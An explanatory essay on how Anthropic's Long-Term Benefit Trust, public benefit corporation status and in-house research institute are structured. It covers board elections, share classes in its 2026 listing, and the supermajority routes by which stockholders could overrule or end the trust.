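# How AI labs use benefit trusts and in-house research institutes, and how to judge them

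## The problem these arrangements address and the legal forms they use

Some companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are for-profit businesses with a declared public mission, and a few have set up bodies to hold themselves to it. A benefit trust is an outside body with legal power over a company's board of directors, usually the power to choose some of its members. An in-house research institute is a unit of the company that studies the effects of AI and publishes what it finds. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has both. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust dates from 2023, and the Anthropic Institute opened in March 2026. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a body with a mission also controls a for-profit company (Fortune, 2026).

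### How an ordinary company works

Stockholders elect a company's directors, who choose and oversee the chief executive. In the 2023 post that introduced its trust, Anthropic listed the ways this default arrangement ties directors to stockholders. Stockholders can vote directors out or sue them for breach of fiduciary duty, the legal obligation of care and loyalty that directors owe. Companies also often pay directors in shares, so the directors' wealth moves with the stock price. Only stockholders have the rights to elect, remove and sue directors, though customers and employees may have contracts to rely on.

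Anthropic has described the question of whether directors may put other people's interests ahead of stockholders' as "the subject of a rich debate". The courts of Delaware, the state where most large American companies incorporate, have been more direct. In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery restated the rule that directors must try to maximise the company's long-term value for its stockholders, and may consider everyone else only as a means to that end (quoted in Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). The board of an ordinary AI company can therefore spend heavily on safety if it believes that accidents would hurt the business, but its legal position is much weaker if it admits that the spending will leave stockholders worse off.

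### The argument from externalities

Anthropic's case for departing from ordinary corporate governance rests on the economic concept of externalities, which are costs or benefits that a transaction creates for people who never agreed to it. Pollution is the usual example of a cost, and Anthropic adds the risk that a bank creates for the whole financial system. Research that helps an entire industry is an external benefit. People who deal with a company directly can protect themselves to some degree, since workers can demand more pay for dangerous jobs and customers can leave. The general public has no contract with the company, so it can't charge the company for harm. Directors who answer only to stockholders have little reason to consider that harm, and ordinary governance serves the public worse as the harm grows.

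Anthropic then claims that AI may have larger externalities than any before, including national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity as a whole, but also enormous benefits to health. It also claims that the laws that restrain other hazardous industries do not yet adequately address AI. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, gave Time an example in May 2024. A company earns more the longer it has the best model on the market, but its safety researchers grow more confident in a model the longer they can test it before release. Each week of testing costs the company money, while much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers.

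The company sees no such conflict in most daily decisions. It argues that profit and safety often help each other, because safety research requires frontier models and building those models requires money. It expects the trust to deal with extreme events and long-range questions. This makes the trust hard to judge from outside, because a long quiet period could mean either that it is working as designed or that it is idle.

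The claim about externalities seems sound, but it is less clear that a company's own governance is the right place for the remedy. In an article quoted by Time, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former OpenAI directors who had voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that profit pressure will make self-regulation unenforceable without outside oversight, and that governments must act. Anthropic could accept most of this, because its own argument depends on the law being late. By that reasoning the trust is a stopgap, though it may still be worth having.

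Competition is a harder problem. A company that holds back a risky model bears all the losses from waiting, and the public gains little if a rival releases a similar model the next month. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document Anthropic used to offer shares to the public in 2026, the blogger Zvi interprets the company's position this way: it will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. If he is right, no change to Anthropic's board would remove some large externalities.

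### The public benefit corporation

Delaware offers a for-profit company with a broader purpose than the ordinary one, the public benefit corporation (PBC). PBCs became available on August 1, 2013, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*, part of an open legal casebook. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's charter (formally the certificate of incorporation) to name at least one specific public benefit. It also requires directors to balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

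The company chooses its own public benefit, which the law defines as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on some group other than stockholders as such. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes two versions of Anthropic's, from charter documents that Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the state. In 2021 the company committed to developing AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later charters replace this with "the long term benefit of humanity". A competent lawyer could probably defend almost any business decision under either wording.

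Lawyers describe the balancing rule in two ways that seem incompatible. Israel told Time that PBC status gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", while the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) wrote that directors "can and must" balance the interests. The statute's wording supports the firm, since it uses "shall". But under section 365(b), directors are deemed to have met the duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The same provision means they owe no duty to the people affected or to those who would enjoy the public benefit. In practice Israel's description is the better guide, because a board that studies the public's interest carefully and then gives it very little weight has probably complied.

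The July 2026 ruling *Drakes Landing* shows how this flexibility applies to a sale of control. MPower Financing, a PBC running short of cash, accepted a rescue from two of its lenders that would let them raise their combined share of the common stock from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued. The court held that PBC directors are not bound by the *Revlon* rule, named after a 1986 case, which obliges an ordinary company's board to seek the best price reasonably available when it sells control. It then dismissed the claims under section 365(b), because the plaintiffs conceded that the directors who approved the deal were disinterested and objected only to how those directors had looked for other offers. Greco and Guarnera note that the court left open whether it might review a PBC board's balancing for reasonableness in some other sale of control.

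This is limited good news for Anthropic. A PBC board can accept less money to pursue another goal and expect a court not to intervene. But nobody in the case complained that MPower had neglected its public benefit, and the same lenient standard would protect a board that had.

PBC status also leaves stockholders with the power to elect and replace directors. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance stockholders' interests against the public interest. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the form legally allows directors to consider the public interest, but does not make them answerable to the public or give them a reason to consider it.

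### A vote without a stake, and a trust to hold it

Anthropic responded by changing who elects its directors. A share normally combines a vote with a claim on the company's profits. A charter can separate the two by creating classes of shares with different rights, and founders have long used such classes to sell most of a company while keeping control of it. Anthropic's Class A share, which the public can buy, carries one vote and a claim on profits. Two other classes in its charter separate votes from profits. The seven co-founders control a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, and the trust has a single Class T share that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

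Morley, Berger and Simmerman write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Class T stock carries a very small financial claim. Whoever votes the stock therefore gains almost nothing from it when profits rise. They were Anthropic's outside lawyers on the design, so this is an insider's account.

Someone has to hold that share. An individual might use the vote for private ends, or die and leave the share to an heir with different aims. Anthropic gave it to a trust. Trustees hold a trust's property and must use it as the trust's terms direct. Normally they must use it for the good of particular people, called beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees fail them. A purpose trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries. Section 3556 of Title 12 of the Delaware Code makes such a trust valid, even if its purpose isn't charitable, as long as that declared purpose is "not impossible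 of attainment", in the text reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack. The trustees may apply the trust's property only to its intended use. Anthropic's trust holds the Class T share, and the trust's purpose mirrors the company's own.

A trust without beneficiaries has an obvious weakness, since nobody in particular loses if the trustees ignore its purpose. Delaware's remedy is the "enforcer", a person whom the trust's terms appoint or, failing that, the Court of Chancery. Unless the terms provide otherwise, somebody with only "a general public interest" in the purpose cannot ask the court to appoint one. A trust can thus exist for the benefit of humanity without giving any ordinary member of humanity the right to enforce it. (Anyone who checks the 2023 article by Morley and his co-authors against the current statute will find that its subsection references no longer match. Delaware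 has since amended the section, through a bill that Plural Policy, a tracker of state legislation, summarises.)

The trust's purpose is hard to change. The Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2026) requires anyone who wants to alter it to use one of two statutory routes. (*Cy pres* is the doctrine by which a court adapts a trust whose original purpose has failed.) But these rules protect only the purpose. The trust's power over the board comes from the Class T share, which Anthropic's charter created, so the trustees could lose their votes even if the purpose stayed intact.

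Anthropic accurately describes the result as "a different kind of stockholder". The design keeps the rule that stockholders elect directors and adds a stockholder with no financial stake.

Suppose a board wants to delay the release of a profitable model by three months for further tests, and the investors object. In an ordinary company, the directors would have to argue that the delay serves long-term value, and the investors could replace them at the next election. In a PBC, the directors could say openly that they were acting for the public, and a lawsuit would probably fail, but the investors could still vote them out. If a trust elects a majority of the board, the investors cannot remove that majority by an ordinary vote. Whether the directors would want the delay depends on whom the trustees have chosen, not on the legal form.

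### Why add a research institute

Neither Delaware form does much to inform people outside the company. A PBC must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least once every two years, but the public sees the report only if the charter or bylaws require publication or the company chooses to release it. Section 3556 contains no duty to publish.

An in-house institute works on this other side of the problem. It is a research unit that a company staffs, funds and houses, and presents as working in the public interest. It is not a special legal form. In its launch post, Anthropic said its institute's goal was to tell the world what the company is learning about the challenges of powerful AI, and to work with outsiders on the risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder, leads it under the new title of Head of Public Benefit. The institute brings together three existing teams. The Frontier Red Team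 tests the limits of what current models can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use them, and Economic Research tracks their effects on jobs and the wider economy. Newer work covers forecasts of AI progress and how AI will interact with the legal system.

The main argument for housing such work in a company is access to inside information. Anthropic says the institute has information that only the builders of frontier systems possess, and promises to report on it candidly. That closeness is also the main reason for doubt, because the institute does not stand apart from the business it studies. One of its founding hires, Zoë Hitzig, has the job of connecting its economic research to model training and development. In the launch post, Anthropic also announced a larger Public Policy team, which promotes the company's positions on subjects such as export controls and infrastructure investment.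 The two units are separate, so it is worth checking which of them produced any Anthropic publication on AI and society.

A research agenda is a published list of the questions an institute intends to study. Outsiders can check the institute's work against the list and ask why it never answered a question. Without a list, they have no way to notice work that the institute dropped or never began.

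The launch post does not mention the trust, but the externalities argument suggests a reason to have both a trust and a research institute. According to that argument, the law lags behind the technology, surely in part because legislators and the public cannot see what the developers see. A trust can influence the company before laws are in place, and published research could help bring those laws about. Neither can replace the other, because the board is free to ignore alarming research, and trustees can press for a wise decision without anyone outside the company learning of it.

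### From the first funding round to the stock market

- **2021.** Anthropic writes a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the investment documents of its Series A, its first large funding round. The committee is not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company uses the interval to rework the legal structure and look for members.
- **2023.** At the close of its Series C round, Anthropic amends its charter to create the Class T stock, and the committee becomes the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
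- **March 2026.** Anthropic launches the Anthropic Institute.
- **June 1, 2026.** Anthropic confidentially submits a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).
- **October 26, 2026.** Anthropic files the prospectus, known as Form S-1, publicly. It covers the sale of Class A shares.
- **November 19, 2026.** Class A shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol ANT.
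- **November 20, 2026.** Anthropic announces that the offering has closed.

The offering was the largest on record. Investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. Anthropic received roughly $91.6 billion of that before fees, and selling stockholders received the rest. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, paid another $26 billion for Class N stock in a private sale. The Class A shares closed at about $97 on their first day, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

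Anthropic remains a PBC, and it warned buyers not to see their investment in "purely transactional terms", though they may still do so. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's report on the amended prospectus. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months. Directors who want to delay a model for the public's sake will have to weigh the delay against those payments.

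## How the trust's vote shapes the board and the company's decisions

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a Class T share in Anthropic that lets its trustees choose directors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his staff run the company day to day, building and selling its models. A trustee who dislikes a decision has to work through the directors, who may not agree.

In late 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap for *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President" or any other employee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* likewise concluded from the 2026 prospectus that only the board can dismiss Amodei.

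### The 2023 phase-in

*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 announcement, described a plan to let the trustees elect and remove a growing number of directors. On a board of five, they would choose one director at first, then two, then three. Each increase depended on a date or a fundraising milestone, so raising money quickly could give the trust a majority sooner, but it was to elect a majority within four years regardless.

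Anthropic also created a board seat to let investors in its Series C and later funding rounds elect one director. Once the trust had its full voting power, it would choose three directors, those investors would choose one, and the other stockholders would choose one.

The Class T stock also gives the trust a weaker right, to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter Anthropic or its business. Notice lets the trustees object before the company acts, but doesn't let them veto the action.

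### The directors the trust has elected

By November 2023 the trust could fill one of the five board seats, according to the spokesperson. It announced its first appointee about six months later.

- **May 2024: Jay Kreps**, co-founder and chief executive of the data software company Confluent. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, left the board at the same time.
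- **May 2025: Reed Hastings**, co-founder and chairman of Netflix.
- **April 14, 2026: Vas Narasimhan**, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the Kreps announcement and asks whether the appointment came on schedule. There may have been no schedule to meet, because the milestones seem to have set when the trustees could first fill a seat, not when they had to. But the delay left the trust with only one director of its choosing, Kreps, on a four-member board for a time after Muehlhauser left. Two of the other directors were Anthropic executives and the third represented investors.

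When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board", well over a year before the four-year deadline in September 2027. But three directors are not a majority of seven. If the board already had seven members, the claim was true only if the trust had elected a fourth, most likely Christopher Liddell, who also sits on the board. Kreps has since left. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston, who reviewed this history before the stock market listing, asked whether the trust really elects a majority and answered "Kinda".

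His caution is reasonable, because the trust's right to fill a board seat adds no vote while the seat is empty. Anyone checking the arrangement should compare the number of seats the trust may fill with the number of its directors now serving, and see how long any gap has lasted.

### The board and the share classes in the 2026 prospectus

For its stock market listing, Anthropic moved to a board of seven. The trust chooses four of them, called the Class T directors. Holders of Class F and Class A shares together elect the other three, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report on an early copy of the filing. Two of those three are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who chairs the board. Anthropic had not yet named the third. The plan does not include the separate investors' seat of 2023.

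Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and NDTV Profit both set out the five classes of stock from the filing, with the following rights.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | General stockholder matters, including three board seats; one vote per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | The same general matters, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
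| T | The trust (one share) | Election and removal of the Class T directors, and generally nothing else | Effectively none |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A limited set of matters | None |

Class N stock lets large partners such as Google and Amazon own part of Anthropic without a vote. If one of them sells to an unrelated buyer, the stock generally converts into Class A and gains a vote. Class E stock gives employees votes but no financial rights. Zvi reports that employees receive it almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and it matters mainly because their votes can help overrule the trust.

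The founders' single Class F share carries a fixed 50.1% of the vote, so it outweighs all Class A shares combined by about 1.004 to 1, however many new Class A shares Anthropic issues. In practice the founders' margin is wider, because many small investors never vote. If holders of a fifth of the Class A votes didn't vote, Class F would have nearly 56% of the votes cast in an election. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares in the prospectus that they cannot swing a director election "regardless of how they vote".

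The co-founders hold the Class F share through a company, Founder LLC, in which each has one vote and a majority decides how to vote the share. Any four of them can therefore direct the whole 50.1%, even if the other three disagree. Each founder also has personal Class A shares, which carry about 1.6% of the total voting power after the offering, according to a second article in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* coverage, on insiders' holdings. If the founders split four to three over a candidate for one of the general seats, and every other stockholder sided with the three, the four would still win by about 56.5% to 43.5%.

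A full vote cannot tie with seven members but could with six. A co-founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, was never a member. Class F begins to expire once two or fewer of the founders or their successors remain.

In an ordinary election, four founders can choose three directors, the trustees can choose four, and public investors can't choose any. But Zvi describes one of the trust's four seats as "trickier" than the others. If the trustees are not free to fill that seat, they can rely on only three of the seven votes, a minority. A regulator or investor should read the charter's terms for that seat before accepting that the trust elects a majority.

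### What "controlled company" means

Nasdaq applies looser governance rules to a controlled company, where a single holder or group has more than half of the voting power to elect directors. Usually that holder is a founder or a parent company with a large investment. Anthropic qualifies because the trust may elect most of the board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays CNBC's reporting on the prospectus.

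A controlled company need not have a majority of independent directors, or fully independent committees to set executives' pay and nominate directors. The exemption does not cover the audit committee, which oversees the accounts. Anthropic has told investors that it expects to use the exemption only for its nominating and corporate governance committee. Financial Express reports that a majority of Anthropic's directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and compensation committees.

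Having an executive on the nominating committee probably has little immediate effect. Such a committee normally finds candidates and recommends them to stockholders, but at Anthropic the founders' vote settles the three general seats. The executive's role would matter more if the committee also suggested names to the trustees, because executives would then help choose the people meant to supervise them. To avoid this, the trustees need a separate source of candidates for the four seats they fill.

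Nasdaq's exemptions are also optional. Anthropic could drop the independent pay committee next year without breaking the exchange's rules. An investor therefore learns less from the company's present practice than they would from a commitment in its charter.

### Four trustees oppose a release

In a hypothetical case, Anthropic plans to release a new model in three weeks. Four of the trust's five trustees have concluded from the test results that the model is not safe enough, but Amodei disagrees.

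The trustees can begin by saying so to him and the directors. This takes no formal vote, and it may be enough, since he knows that the four trustees elect most of his board. But nobody has to follow their advice. Amodei may think they have misread the tests, or that a rival's model already poses the same danger, and he can keep preparing the release while they argue.

The trustees might next ask for more information, such as the full results of a test they have seen only in summary. Their information rights help them make a better argument but don't extend the deadline, so in a three-week dispute a slow answer could use up much of the remaining time.

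The board is the first place where anyone can force a delay. Anthropic has in the past described its board as ultimately responsible for approving high-stakes decisions such as deploying new frontier models. If all seven directors vote on this release, four votes decide it. The Amodeis and the third general director would probably vote together, so a delay would need the votes of all four of the trust's directors. If one of them found the test results reassuring, the delay would fail by four votes to three. It would also fail if one of the trust's seats were empty, as after a resignation, and the vote split three to three.

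The trustees can't instruct their directors how to vote. Directors owe legal duties to the company and its stockholders, not to whoever chose them. PBC status gives directors legal room to vote for caution, and Anthropic has warned investors that its public mission may lead it to delay or abandon commercial opportunities. None of this requires a director who believes a model is safe to vote against it.

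The trustees' remaining option is to replace directors. If two of the four Class T directors side with Amodei, the trustees can vote the Class T share to remove them and elect two others. Four of the five trustees would be more than a simple majority, but the trust's agreement sets the threshold. Neither public investors' shares nor the founders' 50.1% counts in this vote.

The arithmetic is easy at this stage, but the trustees would have a hard time finding two qualified candidates who are willing to join a board in the middle of a fight and able to form an honest opinion of a technical dispute within days. Almost exactly a year passed between the announcements of Kreps and Hastings. Nobody was in a hurry then, so the trust could presumably move faster in an emergency, particularly if the trustees had kept a list of people who had already agreed to serve. Even so, the new directors would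 be as free as the old ones to decide that the model was safe.

If they ordered a delay and Amodei refused, the board could dismiss him. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity, pressed for his return. He was reinstated five days later, and two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's investors and clients spent the weekend after Altman's firing asking Israel, the general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and that he told them it could not.

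Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, was less sure. She told TheWrap that stability was a key aim of the design, but that she could imagine a similar crisis at Anthropic. Her answer now looks more accurate. At the time, the trust elected one of five directors, who could not have dismissed anybody alone. The trust still cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, but the Class T directors it elects now hold four of the seven board seats and can do so if they agree.

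A board that wins a formal vote at Anthropic might still have to give way. Staff and investors could resist, as they did at OpenAI, and the founders could also resist through the supermajority override, which can change or end the trust without the trustees' consent.

All this makes the trust poorly suited to emergencies. In three weeks the trustees could plausibly advise, ask questions and get the matter before the board. Replacing directors would probably take longer, and the model might be public before the new ones took their seats. A late decision would still have some value, because Anthropic runs its models as an online service and can withdraw one after release, but withdrawing it wouldn't undo any harm already done.

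### Whether elections can shape priorities

The better argument for the trust is that it can influence directors' routine work. A board approves budgets, sets executives' pay and decides which risks to ask about, mostly long before anyone proposes a release date. A director whom the trustees chose and could remove has a reason to ask how much of the company's computing power goes to safety research, and the chief executive then has a reason to prepare a good answer. If this works, the trustees will seldom need to remove anyone, and outsiders would notice little more than the company planning its tests earlier.

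TheWrap argues that directors will not easily forget who nominated them and why, and that they will also have to consider their responsibilities to stockholders.

Two of Anthropic's decisions are consistent with the trust having influence, but there is no public evidence that a trust-elected director changed either one. The company limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and it says in its prospectus that it chose not to develop image and video generators in order to save computing power for research and safety. The founders started Anthropic because they worried about safety, so they might well have made the same choices without the trust.

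On the day of the listing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing its systems to be confident that they are safe and will remain under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. As long as he means it, the trust's vote adds little. The vote would matter if he changed his mind under commercial pressure or if a successor never shared his view, but nobody has yet seen it work in those conditions.

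The threat of removal probably doesn't have much influence on directors like these either. Hastings, now the lead independent director, holds 9,410 restricted stock units, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. That is small beside Dario Amodei's holding of close to $20 billion, and presumably beside Hastings's own fortune. A charitable fund that Hastings set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering. He could give up the seat without missing the money. This makes him independent of the chief executive, which is useful, but also fairly independent of the trustees.

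If that is right, the trust influences Anthropic mainly by choosing directors, and much less by making them fear losing their seats. Buddy Shah, then chair of the trust, said it chose Hastings for his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society, in a statement in Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan all made their names running large companies, and none is an AI safety researcher. Zvi thinks the trust itself still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

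This isn't necessarily a fault. Narasimhan runs a company that can't sell a new drug until regulators have examined the trial results, so he may know very well how an organisation behaves when it badly wants a favourable result. But someone has to recognise when a safety test is too weak to support the conclusion, and directors without that training will depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them, or on outside advisers if the board hires any.

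The objection that elections are too blunt a tool for a release decision also applies to the incentive argument, though less strongly. To change one vote on one model, the trustees have to remove a director who also votes on pay, acquisitions and the next chief executive. They may be reluctant to do that if the director is otherwise good at the job, and a director who expects this reluctance has less to fear from disagreeing with them. The threat of removal is more believable when a director has gone against the trust's purpose repeatedly over a year or more, which is the kind of long-range drift Anthropic says it designed the trust to address.

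A release decision needs someone whose regular job is to examine it. Fan and Nguyen, in an article on the governance of AI start-ups for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, propose amending corporate law to require a board-level AI safety committee at such companies. A standing committee could review each model before a release date was fixed, so the trustees would not have to fight over board seats to have the release examined. Because its members would come from the same board, the committee would not settle whose interests the directors favor. A founder who copies the idea should write down whether the committee can block a release or only recommend against it. If it can only recommend, Anthropic's four worried trustees would still need four votes out of seven.

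## Who can overrule or end the trust

Anthropic's charter, the trust agreement and a few contracts give the trustees the right to elect four of the company's seven directors. Anyone who can amend those documents can overrule the trustees or end the trust. Anthropic provided for such amendments from the beginning, and the trust's independence depends largely on who can make them.

### The three amendment routes of 2023

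Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design the trust, described three ways to materially change it. The trustees and the stockholders could agree to the change. Until the trust could elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the directors could also agree to it without the stockholders. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could make the change without the trustees' consent.

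The time limit on agreements between trustees and directors is sensible. Without it, once the trustees choose most of the directors, they could widen their own powers with the help of people they had appointed.

The lawyers call the stockholders' power to act alone "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". They justify it on the grounds that the trust was new, a "modest experiment" in Anthropic's view, and could fail. The trustees might prove foolish or pursue a cause of their own, and nobody could vote them out because they also choose their successors. The required supermajority was to grow over time, partly because more powerful technology would need a firmer commitment.

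Few investors would put billions of dollars into a company without some protection of this kind, but its effect on the public depends on how hard it is to use. If almost all stockholders must agree, they can do little more than remove a trust that has plainly gone wrong. If a small group close to management can end the trust, the company can drop it as soon as the trustees get in its way.

### The thresholds in the 2024 charter

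In 2023, Anthropic did not disclose the percentages of stockholder votes needed to change its charter's terms on the trust. Zach Stein-Perlman published them in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024) after obtaining the charter and its earlier versions from the State of Delaware. Stockholders had to meet the charter's "Transfer Approval Threshold", either in a single count of votes or group by group, and most of the requirements rose on a set date.

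| Route | Whose votes | Until about November 2025 | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single count | All stock entitled to vote generally | 75% | 85% |
| Group by group (all three needed) | Founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| | Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| | Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |

Investors in private funding rounds usually receive preferred stock. The single count left out non-voting preferred stock and any votes attached to the trust's own Class T stock.

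The change of date followed from the "Final Phase-In Date", when the trust gained the right to elect its full majority. The charter set this as the earlier of May 24, 2027 and eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. Stein-Perlman dated it to November 2024, and the higher thresholds applied a year later.

Under the 85% rule, holders of just over 15% of the vote could block a change. The group-by-group route was easier because common stock counted only if the founders held it. In an invented example, the founders have 30% of the general vote, other holders of common stock 10%, Series A investors 10% and later investors 50%. Before November 2025, this route would have needed bare majorities of the founders, Series A and the later investors, or a little over 45% of the total vote. After that date, it would have needed 22.5 points from the founders, 5 from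 Series A and 37.5 from the later investors, or 65% of the total.

Anthropic had told the public that only "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could override the trustees. Stein-Perlman wrote that if this referred to the charter's thresholds, it was "odd and misleading". He was right about the period before November 2025, when three simple majorities would have been enough. The Series A requirement fell slightly, from more than half to exactly half.

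The higher thresholds let small groups of founders block this route. If the seven founders held equal amounts of voting common stock, any two of them would have had 28.6% of it, enough to block a vote that required 75%. In the invented example, those two would have had less than 9% of the total vote, too little to block a single combined vote that required 85%.

### The board vote

Changing these parts of the charter also required approval from at least 75% of the board, which means four directors on a full board of five. While the trust had elected only one director, the other four could have outvoted that director. With two directors elected by the trust, at least one of them had to agree, and with three, at least two.

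A board of seven needs six votes to reach 75%. If the same rule applied to the present board, at least three of the four directors the trust elected would have to vote to weaken it. The trustees could also replace a director who was about to do so.

Empty seats could reduce this protection. While Kreps was the trust's only director on a board of four, the other three made up 75% of the serving directors. If the rule counted serving directors instead of all board seats, those three could have approved an amendment without him.

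By late 2026 one of the trust's four board seats was vacant again. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post from October 7, lists Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan as the trust's directors. It also describes a rule in the charter at that time that gave the chief executive the deciding vote when the board tied. The three directors elected by the trust could therefore lose an ordinary vote to three others, but they could still block a 75% vote.

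With its seats filled, the trust was well protected against a hostile charter amendment. To overrule the trustees without their consent, stockholders would probably have to use another document, most likely the trust agreement.

### The argument that the trust might be powerless

Stein-Perlman wrote *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* before he had seen the charter. He objected that Anthropic took credit for the trust while withholding the facts needed to judge it, such as the size of the supermajority, who held the votes and what the trust agreement contained. He didn't claim to know that the trust had no power, but if Anthropic's leaders and a few friendly investors together had enough votes, the trustees could act only as long as those people approved.

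Stein-Perlman also worried about a statement by Morley and his co-authors that the company, and groups of stockholders who had owned enough of it for long enough, could enforce the trust. This sounded to him like a way to get around the trustees. He later reported that an independent person had told him the clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, though he had not verified this. That is the more natural reading, because the right to enforce an agreement doesn't include the right to change its terms.

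He found answers to some of his questions in the charter. He saw no major problem in it and called this "a small positive update". He thought the 75% board vote would greatly protect the trust once the trust elected three of five directors. But he expected most of the stockholders' power over the trust to come from the trust agreement, which was still secret. He also warned that he lacked the legal background to notice a well-hidden loophole.

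He read the charter to mean that the Class T stock would exist until the trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not take away its holder's powers before then. This seemed too strong, because the charter also set a threshold for changing those powers, so he assumed he had misunderstood.

Two years later, loops read an updated charter and came to a similar conclusion. The Class T share could become ordinary common stock only if both the trust and a supermajority of several other classes agreed. loops found nothing in the charter that would let other stockholders override the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust's own documents.

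This seems to conflict with Morley and colleagues' claim that the charter, the trust agreement and the related contracts use "a single, harmonized set of processes" for amendments. Perhaps loops missed something, or Anthropic has changed the charter since 2023. The difference matters because the Class T share's independence depends on the trustees who vote it. Stockholders who couldn't change the share itself might still be able to amend the trust agreement and change who the trustees are.

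Stein-Perlman's critique was therefore strongest on secrecy, because Anthropic was asking people to trust an arrangement whose most important document no outsider could read. He never showed that the trust was powerless, and the charter gave it more protection than he had feared.

### The trust agreement becomes public

As late as October 22, 2026, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German-language version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, described the trust as opaque. Four days later, Anthropic filed its prospectus with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists "the trust and founder agreements" as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. The charter and bylaw documents are Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5.

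The trust agreement is now public, so investors and journalists can check its amendment clause themselves instead of relying on a summary by the lawyers who worked on it. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts in the same filing, so it is worth checking the trust agreement for redactions too.

Anthropic published the trust agreement more than three years after it began to promote the trust, and only when it wanted to sell shares to the public. Companies that stay private may never publish theirs. If such a company claims that an outside body controls its board but won't release the agreement, a regulator or prospective employee should treat the claim as unproven. A summary by the company is a poor substitute, because who wins a dispute depends on the agreement's percentages and exceptions.

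### What the stock market listing changed

The 2024 thresholds don't fit the listed company. The group-by-group route depended on Series A and other preferred stock, which normally turns into common stock when a company goes public. The founders' Class F share did not yet exist when Stein-Perlman obtained the charter.

Zvi reads the prospectus to mean that the founders (Class F) and the employees (Class E) can together overrule the trust. Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Class E votes "only on certain limited matters". This fits Zvi's reading, but Anthropic does not specify those matters on the cover or explain there how it counts the votes.

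There is a reasonable case for giving employees a say. They know the models better than any outside investor does, and many of them joined because they cared about safety. And because Class E mostly follows pledges to charity, the people with the most votes have given up much of their personal gain. (Someone who plans to give money away may still want there to be a lot of it.)

But employees are not neutral in a dispute between the trustees and the founders. The founders run the company and influence its employees' careers, while few employees are likely to know the trustees. Class E would let employees use a formal vote to apply the kind of pressure that OpenAI's staff put on its board in 2023.

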